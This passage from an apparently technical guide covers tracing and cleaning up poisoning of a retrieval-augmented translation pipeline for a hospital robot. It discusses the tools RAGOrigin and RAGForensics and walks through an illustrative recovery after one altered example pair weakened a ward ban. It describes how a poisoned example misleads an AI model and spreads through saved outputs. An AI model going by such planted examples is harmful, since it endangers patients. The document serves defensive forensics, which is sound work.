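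Their replacement, RAGOrigin, first decides how far down the ranking to look. It gives the answering model the top five documents, then the next five, and so on, and stops once half of these batches fail to reproduce the wrong answer. Checking only the top five could miss poisoned documents ranked just below them, which would move up after the deletion. RAGOrigin then scores each document on its similarity to the question, how well it helps a second model predict the question's wording, and how likely it makes the wrong answer. It standardizes and averages these scores, divides the documents into two groups, and treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

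Across five question sets and nine attacks, RAGOrigin flagged at most 3% of the harmless documents. With the flagged documents removed, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost no more than $0.0004 in model fees.

Neither tool fits a translation pipeline without changes. A correct pair such as "Stay out of atom_2 until you reach atom_1" also makes the formula ¬isolation U lab more likely, so RAGForensics might flag it even though the altered "avoid" pair caused the error. RAGOrigin always divides the documents into two groups, so it would mark some as responsible even if the translator had made the mistake unaided. For a library of 137 pairs, the removal test with an equivalence check is more direct. Searching below the retrieval cutoff is still worthwhile, because there may be copies of a bad pair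 there. Both tools also need someone to report a wrong answer, which may never happen with a weakened ban. Quan and colleagues describe this kind of tracing as a complement to filters like theirs.

### Recovering from the altered "avoid" example

Suppose a ward coordinator sees the robot pass through the isolation ward on its way back from the lab. The logged formula, ¬isolation U lab, bans the robot from the ward only until it reaches the lab. Removing pair 31 from the prompt restores the permanent ban, and the change history shows that someone altered the pair's formula four weeks ago. The counts that follow are illustrative.

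The hospital first limits the damage. The operator restores only pair 31, because going back to the release from four weeks ago would also undo legitimate changes, such as a new ward closure. The operator also stops the pipeline from saving translations, sets aside those it has saved since the change, and keeps a copy of the bad library for the investigation.

According to the log, the altered version of pair 31 entered the prompt for 120 of the 2,000 route requests made since the change. Fifteen of these requests set standing goals, such as a nightly supply round, that the robot is still carrying out. The hospital pauses all 15 before starting the slower work.

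The pipeline then translates the 120 requests again, using the restored original of the altered pair and other reviewed pairs but none of the saved translations. An equivalence check finds that 84 of the new formulas mean the same as the old ones and 36 don't. The 84 could still be wrong for some other reason, but the altered pair probably made no difference to them.

A reviewer reads the 36 disagreements. In 30, the old formula failed to capture a permanent ban. In four, the user wanted a temporary ban and the new translation is wrong. The wording of the other two is ambiguous, so the reviewer asks the people who made the requests. Replacing all 36 formulas automatically would have introduced at least four new errors.

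Six of the 30 wrong formulas belong to standing goals. The hospital corrects these and checks the new plans before the robot resumes, while the other nine paused goals can restart unchanged. The remaining 24 were for deliveries the robot has already finished. Its recorded routes show that it went through the ward on five of them, and the infection-control team needs a list of those five.

The pipeline had saved six of the 30 wrong translations as new examples, which may have caused more errors. The operator searches the log for each of the six and repeats the process.

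| Search | Bad pairs searched for | Additional requests found | Wrong formulas | Wrong formulas saved as new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 120 | 30 | 6 |
| Second | 6 | 45 | 10 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 177 | 42 | 8 |

The third search finds no more bad copies, so the operator can stop searching and delete the eight saved pairs. The operator needs to treat standing goals and completed routes from the second and third searches the same way as those from the first. The other translations the operator set aside can return to the library once they pass the usual admission rules.

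Without a record of retrieved pairs, the hospital would have to translate all 2,000 requests again. If the translator's formulas change in meaning between runs for 5% of requests, retranslating everything would produce about 100 disagreements unrelated to the attack, compared with about nine among the 177. If the hospital had kept the old library versions and the embedding model, it could instead recover the missing record by repeating the retrieval step.

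Copies of the altered pair may also exist in backups or at other hospitals with the same supplier. The supplier should keep a list of which sites have which release, and each pipeline should check each release against a list of withdrawn ones before loading it. Finally, the operator adds the coordinator's case, including the return trip, to the regression set and runs the full set before allowing the pipeline to save translations again.
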